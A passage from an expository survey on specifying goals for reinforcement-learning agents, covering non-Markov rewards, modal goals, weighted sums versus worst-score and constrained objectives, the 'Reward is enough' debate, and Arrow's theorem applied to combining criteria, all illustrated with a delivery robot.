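Whether a reward is Markov also depends on what the state records. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state shows only current requests and deliveries, this reward is not Markov. It becomes Markov if the state also has a yes-or-no entry recording whether a request is unmet.

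The same remedy works for "always move in the same direction" if the state records the direction of the agent's first move as well as its position. The designer can then permit any direction on the first move and only the recorded direction after that. A reward of 0 for permitted moves and −1 for others makes a policy optimal exactly when it keeps going the way it started. For the self-check robot, the state must record whether the last shift included a check, and the reward is −1 whenever the robot repeats its last choice. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also resolved the two-state example by constructing new states.

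Adding memory increases the number of states. On a grid of 100 squares, recording the first direction raises the number from 100 to 401, which is the starting state plus four copies of the grid. The self-check robot goes from two states to five. These increases are small because the designer knows what the goal requires the agent to remember. Recording the whole history adds far more states. With ten states and four actions there are 40 possible state-action pairs, so there are up to 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible records of the last five steps alone. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards rather than rewards that depend on the whole history.

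Software can help keep the memory small. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that determines what to add to the state when rewards are written as formulas about the past. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) shows how to construct the smallest equivalent decision process for a similar language. Gaon and Brafman consider an agent that doesn't know what the reward depends on. They present algorithms that learn both a suitable memory and a policy from experience, and prove that some versions eventually converge to an optimal policy.

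The agent must also be able to see the memory. If it sees only its position, moving left from the same square will sometimes earn 0 and sometimes −1 for reasons it can't observe, and standard learning algorithms lose their guarantees. The 2017 paper points out that a reward that arrives only when a whole sequence satisfies the formula gives the agent little guidance along the way. The penalty for changing direction avoids this problem because the agent receives it at the first wrong move.

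### Other ways to state the goal

A designer can also give up Markov rewards altogether. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, counting one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. Three of them are useful for the self-check goal:

- An outer nonlinear Markov reward applies a function to the policy's expected discounted reward.
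- A reward machine has a few internal states of its own, which it uses as memory to decide which reward applies at each step.
- A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole history, and policies rank by the probability that it comes out true.

In the table, c is the expected discounted number of checks. The reward machine gives −1 for repeating the last choice, and the formula requires shifts with a check to alternate with shifts without one.

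| Method | Day or Night | Never or Always | Coin toss on every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| −(c − 5)² | −0.07 | −25 | 0 |
| Reward machine | 0 | −9 | −4.5 |
| Probability that the formula holds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods separate the acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones. The function −(c − 5)² gives Day and Night the same value, but it ranks the coin toss above both. Only the last two methods rank the coin toss below the acceptable policies, because they account for the order of events.

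Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these three methods can express a task that the other two cannot, so neither reward machines nor temporal logic is better in general. The same is true of two further methods, one that ranks policies by their long-run average reward and one that adds a term for how random the policy is. Some of the 17 methods can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

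### Goals about what the agent could do

Memory records what has happened, so it doesn't help when a goal concerns what could happen. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward depends on the environment's transition function as well as the state and action.

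Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can rank the policies exactly as the modal reward does. No single ordinary reward can do so in every environment, unless the modal reward's ranking never really depended on the transition function. For example, suppose the delivery robot can leave a building through a door that locks behind it. A penalty for going through the door expresses the instruction correctly there, but if the door opened from both sides, the same reward would penalize a harmless action.

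They consider it unsatisfactory to need a different reward for each environment, because someone would have to work out in advance which states allow a return, and the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents learn in environments that nobody has mapped. The objection is weaker for a robot with a floor plan. A program can work backwards from the starting state to find every state from which the robot can return, and then penalise any move that leaves this set. The program has to repeat the calculation whenever the building changes in a way that affects where the robot can go, such as when someone changes a lock.

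Ordinary goals can depend on the environment in a similar way. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the effects of two actions are swapped, so the action that keeps the agent in place in the first environment moves it to the other state in the second. A reward that depends only on the state can mark the same set of acceptable policies in either environment, but no single reward of this kind works in both. The designer can solve this by rewarding actions as well as states, because the acceptable actions are the same in both environments. This doesn't work for the locked door, where the same action is acceptable in one building and unacceptable in the other.

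## Weighted sums, thresholds and the policies they cannot select

A designer who cares about several criteria can write a separate reward function for each one. A policy's score on each criterion is its expected discounted total of the corresponding reward. The most common rule for choosing a policy from these scores is to take a weighted sum. This only makes sense if the designer can measure each criterion on a numerical scale, not merely rank the policies by it.

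### When several rewards reduce to one

A weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward, so any standard learning algorithm can maximise it. Skalse and Abate consider rules that completely order all policies, including randomised ones, using only the policies' scores on the original rewards. They prove that if any Markov reward produces the same ordering as such a rule in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

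The proof uses the fact that a policy's score on each criterion and its value under any single Markov reward are all linear functions of its occupancy measure. Because the rule depends only on the scores, two policies with the same scores are tied, so the single reward must give them the same value. A linear function that changes only when one of the scores changes must be a weighted sum of those scores, plus a constant. The argument needs randomised policies because their occupancy measures fill in the space between those of the deterministic policies.

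John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people in 1955. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate had to extend this result because a decision process can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

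### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the delivery robot's routes affect two streets, and each street scores a route by how much peace and quiet it leaves the residents.

| Policy | First street | Second street | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Centre | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Centre is Pareto-optimal because each of the other routes is worse for one of the streets, but no sensible weights select it. With weights w₁ and w₂, Left scores 10w₁ and Right scores 10w₂. The higher of these is at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂), while Centre scores only 4(w₁ + w₂). Centre wins if both weights are −1, with −8 against −10 for the others, but those weights reward disturbance and would rank a route scoring (0, 0) even higher.

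A rule that picks the policy with the best worst score selects Centre, because its lower score is 4 and the others' are 0.

Now suppose the robot may toss a fair coin between Left and Right. The coin toss has expected scores of (5, 5), which beat Centre's on both streets, so Centre is no longer Pareto-optimal and the worst-score rule picks the coin toss instead. No weighted sum selects the coin toss alone, because equal weights tie it with Left and Right, and unequal weights put Left or Right ahead of it.

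### Four rules and the cases in which they reduce

The coin toss also shows why no Markov reward can reproduce the worst-score rule here. The rule ties Left with Right but ranks a mixture of the two above both, whereas under a weighted sum, a mixture of two tied policies always ties with them.

Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to this rule and three others. Each reduces to a Markov reward only in special cases:

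| Rule | When a Markov reward gives the same ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Every other criterion ties all policies, or ranks them exactly as the first does or in reverse |
| Best worst score | One criterion always has the lowest score |
| Most thresholds met | All policies meet the same thresholds |
| Maximise one score, subject to a threshold on another | No policy reaches the threshold, every policy does, or both criteria rank all policies the same way |

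Under strict priority, the "first" criterion means the earliest one on which the policies differ. A weighted sum can break ties on it only by giving weight to a later criterion, and a large gain on the later criterion can then outweigh a small loss on the first.

The worst-score rule has another special case that Skalse and Abate's statement omits. Suppose the first criterion ranges from −1 to 1 and the second is always twice the first. The second is lower when both are negative and the first is lower when both are positive, so neither is always lowest. But both criteria and the lower of the two scores rank the policies in the same order, so the reward for either criterion alone reproduces the rule.

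Ranking policies by how many thresholds they meet creates too few levels to match a Markov reward. With two thresholds there are only three levels, because a policy can meet none, one or both. If a Markov reward gives two policies different values, it creates infinitely many levels, because randomising between those policies produces every value in between.

The fourth rule ranks policies that miss the threshold by how close they come to it, and the rest by the other criterion. A weighted sum instead trades the two criteria off at the same rate whether or not a policy meets the threshold.

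Three of these rules still have a scalar representation, although the scalar isn't an expected total of step-by-step rewards. The worst score is one number per policy, and so is the number of thresholds met. For the fourth rule, let J₁ be the score with the threshold c, and J₂ the score to maximise. We can assign J₁ − c, which is negative, to a policy that misses the threshold, and e raised to the power J₂, which is always positive, to one that meets it. Strict priority has no scalar representation except in special cases, because outside them the scores fill part of a plane.

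### When expected scores are the right measure

Whether the coin toss is better than Centre depends on what the scores are for. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day for 250 days, and residents care about their total over the year. Centre gives each street 1,000. Tossing a coin each morning gives each street 1,250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 79, and the chance that either street gets less than 1,000 is only about 0.1%. Alternating between Left and Right gives each street exactly 1,250. Expected scores are a good guide here because each street's total is summed over many days.

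If there is only one trip, the coin toss leaves one street with 0. A designer who wants every trip to be tolerable for both streets should first find the lower score on each possible trip, then average those scores. Centre then scores 4 and the coin toss scores 0. Averaging first and then taking the lower score gives Centre 4 and the coin toss 5, which reverses the ranking.

Taking the lower score of each trip before averaging over trips is a form of expected utility, because each complete trip has a single utility. It satisfies independence, and a robot that uses it never gains by tossing a coin. But it may still be impossible to express this utility as a Markov reward unless the state records both running totals, because the value of helping one street depends on how each has fared so far.

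Skalse and Abate blur this distinction in their informal explanation of the worst-score rule. They imagine an agent that can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step, and suggest that its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has. That is true if the rule applies to the actual totals. If it applies to expected totals, as in their theorem, tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, because it makes the two expected totals equal and their sum is the same whatever the agent does.

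### Weighted sums applied in turn

When an agent can randomise freely, its possible expected scores form a convex set, meaning the set contains every average of its points. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows exactly how weighted sums relate to Pareto-optimal points in such a set. The paper is about societies, where each person's utility is a criterion, but the same mathematics applies to an agent's scores.

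Maximising a single weighted sum almost characterises Pareto optimality. If every weight is positive, any point that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal. Every Pareto-optimal point also maximises some sum whose weights are positive or zero. Requiring all the weights to be positive can exclude some of these points, but allowing zero weights can include points that aren't Pareto-optimal.

For example, suppose the possible scores fill a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −1), with a quarter circle on top that curves from (1, 0) up to (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, because any increase in the second score lowers the first. Any positive weight on the second score moves the maximum up the curve, away from (1, 0). A weight of zero makes (1, 0) tie with every point directly below it, including (1, −1), which is worse.

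Che and colleagues solve this by maximising several weighted sums in turn, each over the points left by the previous round. They prove that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some finite sequence of these rounds, where no weight is negative and the weights in the final round are all positive. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are criteria. In the example, weights of (1, 0) leave the right-hand edge of the square, and weights of (1, 1) then pick its top point, (1, 0).

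Replacing a zero weight with a very small positive one selects a point close to the original. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points selected by positive weights. With three or more criteria, however, such a limit may not be Pareto-optimal, so being a limit is not an exact test of Pareto optimality.

Extra rounds are needed only when the set of possible expected scores has a curved boundary. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, the set has flat sides, and its corners come from deterministic policies. Che and colleagues show that one round with positive weights is enough in that case. Curved boundaries can arise when the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as speeds or steering angles.

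The theorem gives weights for a point already chosen, and a different menu may need different weights. Suppose roadworks close Centre and reduce Right's scores to (0, 4). Under the worst-score rule, the robot now picks Left with probability 2/7 and Right otherwise, which gives each street about 2.86. This point maximises a weighted sum only if Left and Right tie, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 to 5. On the original menu the ratio was 1 to 1, and a robot that kept those weights would now always choose Left. The worst-score rule selects a Pareto-optimal point from each menu, but no single set of weights is consistent with both choices.

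Che and colleagues also construct a single function that the chosen point maximises, but its formula contains the point itself, so, like the labels 1 and 0 for a single menu, it can't be used to predict the next choice. If a designer instead fixed the sequence of weights in advance and applied it to every menu, the agent would have a lexicographic expected utility.

### Maximising one score under a limit on another

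Engineers often prefer a limit to a weight, because "disturb at most two pedestrians per trip" is easier to agree on than how much weight to give each pedestrian disturbed. A constrained Markov decision process maximises one expected total while keeping other expected totals within limits. Suppose the robot has two routes and may disturb an average of at most two pedestrians per trip.

| Route | Reward | Pedestrians disturbed |
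|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 8 |
| Quiet | 2 | 0 |

If the robot must always take the same route, only Quiet is allowed, and it earns 2. If the robot takes Quick with probability 1/4, it disturbs two pedestrians on average and earns 4. The best policy randomises because this uses the allowance that Quiet leaves unused. Usually only a little randomness is needed. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses a result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book to show that some optimal policy needs no more random actions in any state than there are constraints.

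The best policy can also depend on where the robot starts. Suppose the robot chooses between Quick and Quiet at a crossing. From the depot it reaches the crossing without disturbing anyone, but from the station it always disturbs one pedestrian on the way. A robot from the station has only one disturbance left, so it should take Quick with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. No policy that depends only on the robot's current state is best from both starting points. By contrast, *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that a discounted process without constraints always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

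If the robot started at the station and used the depot's policy, it would disturb three pedestrians on average and break the limit. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how far a policy falls short of the optimum when the starting distribution changes, but only for starting distributions under which the policy still meets the constraints.

Both effects occur because the limit applies to an average calculated at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also requires the limit to hold from every later point, and proves that a deterministic policy can then be optimal. In the example, once the coin toss selects Quick, the expected number of pedestrians disturbed is eight, which is above the limit, so the stricter rule forbids the toss. A limit of zero also forbids it, because any chance of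 taking Quick would raise the average above zero.

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate two of the expected-utility axioms. The two routes illustrate how one of these, independence, fails. Quiet is better than Quick because Quick breaks the limit. Suppose each route is replaced with a lottery that gives Quiet with probability 3/4 and the original route otherwise. The lottery that includes Quick disturbs two pedestrians and earns 4 on average, so it beats the other lottery, which always gives Quiet. Mixing both routes with the same option has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

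Another route, Side, which earns 6 and disturbs exactly two pedestrians, shows that continuity fails. Side is better than Quiet, which is better than Quick, so continuity requires some mixture of Side and Quick to be exactly as good as Quiet. No mixture is, because any chance of Quick breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than Quiet, while Side alone is better. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the odd behaviour of constrained processes to the fact that they violate both axioms, whereas lexicographic processes violate only continuity.

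A designer can try to replace the limit with a penalty for each pedestrian. In the original two-route example, a penalty of 1 makes Quick and Quiet both worth 2, so every mixture of them is worth 2. The correct policy is then optimal, but so is always taking Quick. The robot always takes Quiet if the penalty is slightly higher, and always takes Quick if it is slightly lower. This may help explain why Agnihotri (2025) complains, in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, that penalty methods often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate during training.

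Agnihotri also applies constraints to language models, using a training method that maximises one objective and keeps the others above adjustable thresholds. In one test, the method is used to train a helpful assistant with different thresholds for harmlessness. If the threshold applies to an average over many answers, very harmless answers can make up for a few harmful ones, just as trips on Quiet make up for trips on Quick. A designer who wants every answer to be acceptable needs a condition on each answer.

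### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, a single number at each step. They wrote that reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

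Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives and that a weighted combination limits which solutions an agent can find. Their main example was a policy that, like Centre, lies in a dent in the set of best trade-offs. They also noted that some lexicographic orderings have no scalar representation.

The example holds for an agent that must choose one deterministic policy, or that cares about each trip separately. It has less force when the agent can randomise and only expected totals matter, because randomising fills in the dent. A weighted sum can still fail to single out one policy, as with the coin toss, but every trade-off that nothing else beats is then optimal for some choice of weights.

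The claim about attitudes to risk is more doubtful. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A cautious designer may prefer the first, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists usually express such caution by replacing the total with a function of it that flattens out, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order must have totals that differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Taking the logarithm preserves the order but changes the totals in a different way, so no Markov reward can produce it.

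A defender of scalar reward can reply that the designer could include the time and the total so far in the state, then reward each step by how much it raises the logarithm of that total, adjusted for discounting. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether "reward" means a number that can depend on the whole history or only on the state as the designer first defined it.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, help an agent adapt. Suppose the robot weights the first street twice as heavily as the second, so that Left, Right and Centre score 20, 10 and 12. If the designer reverses the weights, a robot that stored both streets' scores can immediately calculate the new totals of 10, 20 and 12. A robot that stored only the old totals has to learn the new ones. This is a good reason to keep the scores separate even when the robot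 always chooses by weighted sum.

Silver and colleagues said that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the vector problem is the more general one, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. That is correct, but the agent still needs a rule for comparing vectors, and if that rule gives each policy a number to be maximised, the agent is maximising a scalar. Their further claim, that a powerful AI system with a scalar reward would carry unacceptable risks, also depends on the rule, because a separate entry for safety gives no protection if the rule lets other entries outweigh it.

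### Hunger, thirst and survival limits

Vamplew and colleagues support their case with biology. Evolution may select for reproductive success alone, but animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact through separate systems. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two.

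Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that having many drives does not rule out a scalar reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance changes with circumstances, the state can record those circumstances. Their own argument is about homeostasis, a body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and acidity within survivable bounds. They describe a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a survivable limit then faces a constrained decision process. Its goal can violate the independence axiom, and its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with equal odds.

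This argument assumes that the budget limits average risk. Many bodily limits apply to actual values instead, because an animal dies when its temperature goes too high, even if its expected temperature was safe. A designer could give death a very low utility and use ordinary expected utility to weigh its probability against the benefits of food. If the limit must instead hold from every point onwards, the animal has no need to randomise. Homeostatic goals therefore pose a problem for scalar reward only if the body's limits are read as limits on average risk.

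Hamidi and Deacon also cite experiments in which artificial agents with several competing modules did better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. These results are evidence that separate objectives can make learning easier, but they don't show that a single reward couldn't express the same goal.

### Training with vector rewards

Recent methods that learn rewards from people's judgements often keep the objectives separate during training but still use weighted sums to choose policies. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model for each of several "teachers", who compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. In one simulated task, one teacher wants a running robot to go fast and the other wants it to save energy. The method then trains six policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers' rewards, and the people involved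 choose among them. Because each policy maximises a weighted sum, the main method cannot aim for a compromise like Centre, although the paper reports that it also works with non-linear rules.

They compared the method with two simpler ones, which averaged the teachers' rewards or pooled all their feedback into one reward model. Both made little progress in the four test environments. This comparison favours a set of policies, because each teacher's result comes from whichever policy served that teacher best, and the simpler methods each produced only one policy. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also trained six policies. On a measure of how good and how varied the trade-offs were, the new method clearly did better in one environment, and the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other in the other three. Most of the teachers were computer programs, and in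 the one test with human feedback, the researchers were the teachers.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that collecting separate feedback for each objective effectively reduces the problem to several single-objective ones. In their approach, an expert compares whole trajectories and may answer that neither is better because the objectives conflict. A model can then learn a vector reward from these answers. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers, which is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. But Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all the possible answers sensibly has a convex loss for every answer.

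For example, an expert comparing two trajectories on speed and safety is likely to report a conflict when the first is much faster but less safe, and also when it is much slower but safer. Halfway between these cases the trajectories are equal, so the expert should be unlikely to report a conflict. The loss for reporting a conflict is then low at both ends and high in the middle, which makes it non-convex. Training may therefore settle on a reward that is not the best fit to the expert's answers.

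## Combining rankings that share no scale

A weighted sum needs a numerical score on every criterion, which a designer may not have. Someone watching the delivery robot may be able to tell which of two routes disturbs pedestrians less, but not by how much. Each criterion then gives only a ranking of the viable policies, and the designer has to combine these rankings.

An obvious method is to rank one policy above another if more criteria favour it. Suppose routes A, B and C all deliver the parcel by noon.

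| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery use | A | B | C |
| Disturbance | B | C | A |
| Delay | C | A | B |

A beats B on battery use and delay, B beats C on battery use and disturbance, and C beats A on disturbance and delay. Each route therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria, so none is best. Such cycles are uncommon when there are few rankings. Three criteria can rank three routes without ties in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of those ways produce a cycle.

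The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem for voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) reports that Kenneth May applied it to individuals in 1954. Experiments had found cycles in people's preferences, and May suggested that people were choosing whichever option was better on more criteria.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. His theorem is about voters, but criteria can take their place. A method takes one ranking from each criterion, ties allowed, and returns an overall ranking. Arrow's conditions are:

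- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ordering.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of x and y depends only on how each criterion compares x and y. (This is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.)

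Arrow proved that if there are at least three policies and finitely many criteria, any method that meets these conditions has a dictator. This is a criterion such that whenever it ranks x strictly above y, the combined ranking does too. Majority counting has no dictator, but in the robot's case it produces a cycle instead of an ordering.

A common proof uses decisive groups of criteria. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, x ranks above y overall whenever every criterion in the group ranks x above y.

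1. Suppose a group prevails on one pair, putting x above y when all other criteria rank y above x. Let the group rank three policies x, y, z, and let the others rank y above both x and z. Overall, x is above y by assumption and y is above z by weak Pareto, so x is above z. The other criteria may rank x and z either way, so by independence the group always prevails on x over z. Repeating this argument extends the result to every pair, so the group is decisive.
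2. Split a decisive group of two or more criteria into parts G and H. Let G rank the policies x, y, z, let H rank them y, z, x, and let any remaining criteria rank them z, x, y. The whole group ranks y above z, so y is above z overall. If x is also above z, then G has prevailed alone and is decisive by step 1. Otherwise z is at least as good as x, so y is above x. Only H ranks y above x, so H is decisive.
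3. By weak Pareto, the group of all criteria is decisive. Applying step 2 repeatedly shrinks it to a single criterion, the dictator.

The rankings in step 2 have the same pattern as the robot's cycle. The result must be an ordering, so one part of the group has to prevail against all the other criteria.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) give another proof in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. They represent each criterion's ranking by numerical scores and show that some weighted sum of these scores determines the result, except when the sums are equal. Since only the rankings count, multiplying one criterion's scores by a thousand must leave the result unchanged. If two criteria had positive weights, the multiplication could reverse the result when the criteria disagree, so only one criterion can have a positive weight.

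### From a dictator to a list of priorities

Arrow's theorem doesn't settle how to rank two policies that the dictator ranks equally. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that repeating the argument gives a second dictator for those ties, then a third, and so on. This procedure covers every criterion if we strengthen weak Pareto to require that policies tied on every criterion also tie overall, and that a policy at least as good on every criterion and better on one ranks higher.

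This is because, when the first criterion ties all the policies, the others can still rank them in any way and Arrow's conditions still hold, so one of the others must be a dictator. By independence, that criterion also decides between any two policies that tie on the first, however the first ranks the other policies. Repeating the argument for the remaining ties eventually leaves one criterion, which decides them by the stronger Pareto condition. The result is a full lexicographic ordering. *Arrovian juntas* proves a related theorem in which the list of priorities can omit some or all of the criteria, and every option ties if the list is empty.

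Peter Fishburn gave a different derivation in 1975, for a single preference over options with several attributes. It relies on an axiom called noncompensation (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021, *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*). If x beats y on the same attributes on which w beats z, and loses to y on the same attributes on which w loses to z, then x is preferred to y exactly when w is preferred to z. For example, if the robot prefers North to South because North causes less disturbance, despite using more battery, then it must prefer the less disturbing route in every other pair with the same tradeoff, however small the reduction in disturbance and however large the increase in battery use.

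Majority counting also satisfies noncompensation, because it depends only on which criteria favour each option. But it can produce cycles, which violate transitivity. The ordering requirements in Fishburn's theorem rule out such methods and leave a "hierarchy of dictators".

Goswami and colleagues replace noncompensation with a weaker condition. With two attributes, it applies to any closed set of options that are all worse than every option outside the set. If the set contains an option A that is better on the first attribute and an option B that is better on the second, it must also contain a version of B that is slightly better on the first attribute. The condition isn't stated in terms of trade-offs, but it excludes a common kind, in which an agent adds the two attributes together. For such an agent, the options with a total of at most 10 include (10, 0) and (0, 10), but any improvement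 of (0, 10) on the first attribute takes the total above 10.

### Whether a designer should accept the conditions

These theorems support lexicographic selection only if the designer accepts their conditions. Suppose one route saves half the battery but takes a second longer, and another saves 1% of the battery but takes an hour longer. The two cases look the same to a designer who has only the rankings, but one who knows the amounts needs a reason to ignore them. The designer also has to decide which criterion should come first, because the theorems don't determine that.

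Unrestricted domain is questionable too. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. The same is true of battery use once the routes are fixed. Fishburn's derivation avoids this objection because it concerns one preference over a fixed set of options. But it assumes noncompensation, which directly rules out letting a large advantage on one attribute make up for a small disadvantage on another.

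Goswami and colleagues defend lexicographic choice where differences between options are never marginal. In their example, one phone is priced at $479.99 and another, with twice the storage and a better camera, at $599.99. Because the prices differ by $120, a buyer who puts price first would not be rejecting much better features to save a few cents. The same defence could apply to a robot whose routes always differ substantially on the first criterion.

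### Scores that can be compared

One way to avoid a dictator is to use scores that are comparable across criteria. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that there is still a dictator if each criterion's scores have their own arbitrary zero and unit, because the designer can rescale one criterion without rescaling the others. If all the scores share a unit, weak Pareto and continuity lead to a weighted sum instead.

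A natural zero on each scale may not help either. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof that a continuous ordering still has a dictator when the scores can be positive or negative and have no common unit. However, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if all scores are positive, the designer can raise each to a chosen power and multiply the results.

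Battery use and disturbance are positive amounts, so the robot can multiply them for each route and prefer the route with the lowest product. North scores 40 × 3 = 120, North-minus 123 and South 225. Measuring battery use in another unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the designer still has to choose what power to raise each amount to before multiplying. Cubing battery use gives North 192,000 and South 140,625, which puts South ahead.

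Sometimes a designer can compare levels across criteria but not differences, for example by judging that a route's disturbance is less acceptable than its battery use. The designer can then rank policies by their worst level, breaking ties by the next worst. This lexicographic rule, called leximin, gives priority to whichever criterion is worst rather than to a fixed one. *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings* (Gevers, 1979) characterises orderings that compare levels between people and treat everyone alike.

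Grades can work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. When criteria take the place of voters, "acceptable" must mean the same for battery use as for disturbance. If best, middle and worst in the robot's table mean good, acceptable and poor, all three routes have a median grade of acceptable, so they tie.

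Learned rewards also need a common scale before a designer can add them. In the model that Adikari and colleagues use, a reward difference of 1 between two clips means a teacher picks the better clip about 73% of the time. The unit therefore depends on how consistently the teacher answers, which may have little to do with how important the teacher's objective is.

### Restricting the rankings or relaxing the result

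Cycles disappear if the criteria can produce only certain rankings. Suppose the robot can travel slowly, at medium speed or fast. Battery use ranks these options slow, medium, fast; delay ranks them fast, medium, slow; and disturbance ranks them medium, slow, fast. Each criterion ranks one speed highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority counting gives an ordering when the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. In this example, the ordering is medium, slow, fast.

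With an even number of criteria, this can fail. If one criterion ranks three policies C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, majority counting ties A with B and B with C, but ranks C above A. Both rankings are single-peaked when the policies are arranged in the order B, C, A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines single-peaked rankings and two other restrictions as a way to combine the metrics researchers use to compare AI models.

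Another option is to drop independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Borda's method does. It gives points for each position in a ranking and adds them up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place and one for last. B leads A by 11 points to 10. If one voter moves B from second place to last, A leads by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed their mind about which of A and B is better.

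Finally, the designer can accept less than a complete ordering. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy, which here is a fixed group of criteria. The combined ranking places x above y if every criterion in the group does, but never if any of them places y above x. If the group contains all three of the robot's criteria, each can veto ranking one route above another. No route in the cycle then ranks above another, so the robot still has to pick one.

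### A number for each pair of lotteries

In 1982 Fishburn introduced a representation that allows cycles, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries. The number is positive if p is better than q, negative if it is worse, and zero if neither is better. Skew-symmetric means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Bilinear means that φ(p, q) is an average over the pairs of outcomes that the two lotteries can produce:

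φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q. The general form requires neither transitivity nor independence (*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, 2015).

For the robot's cycle, we can let φ(x, y) be the number of criteria that favour x minus the number that favour y.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
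|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

These numbers violate independence as well as transitivity. A is better than B, but if we mix each of them equally with C, the comparison becomes ¼ × (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼, so the mixture with B is better.

Even so, some lottery is always unbeaten if there are finitely many outcomes. Imagine a game in which one player picks p, the other picks q, and the first scores φ(p, q) while the second scores −φ(p, q). By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee scoring at least v, and the second can guarantee that the first scores no more than v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the players' positions are identical, so v = −v, which makes v 0. Some lottery p therefore has φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, which means that no lottery beats it. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*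 (2017) notes that this existence result was already in Fishburn's work.

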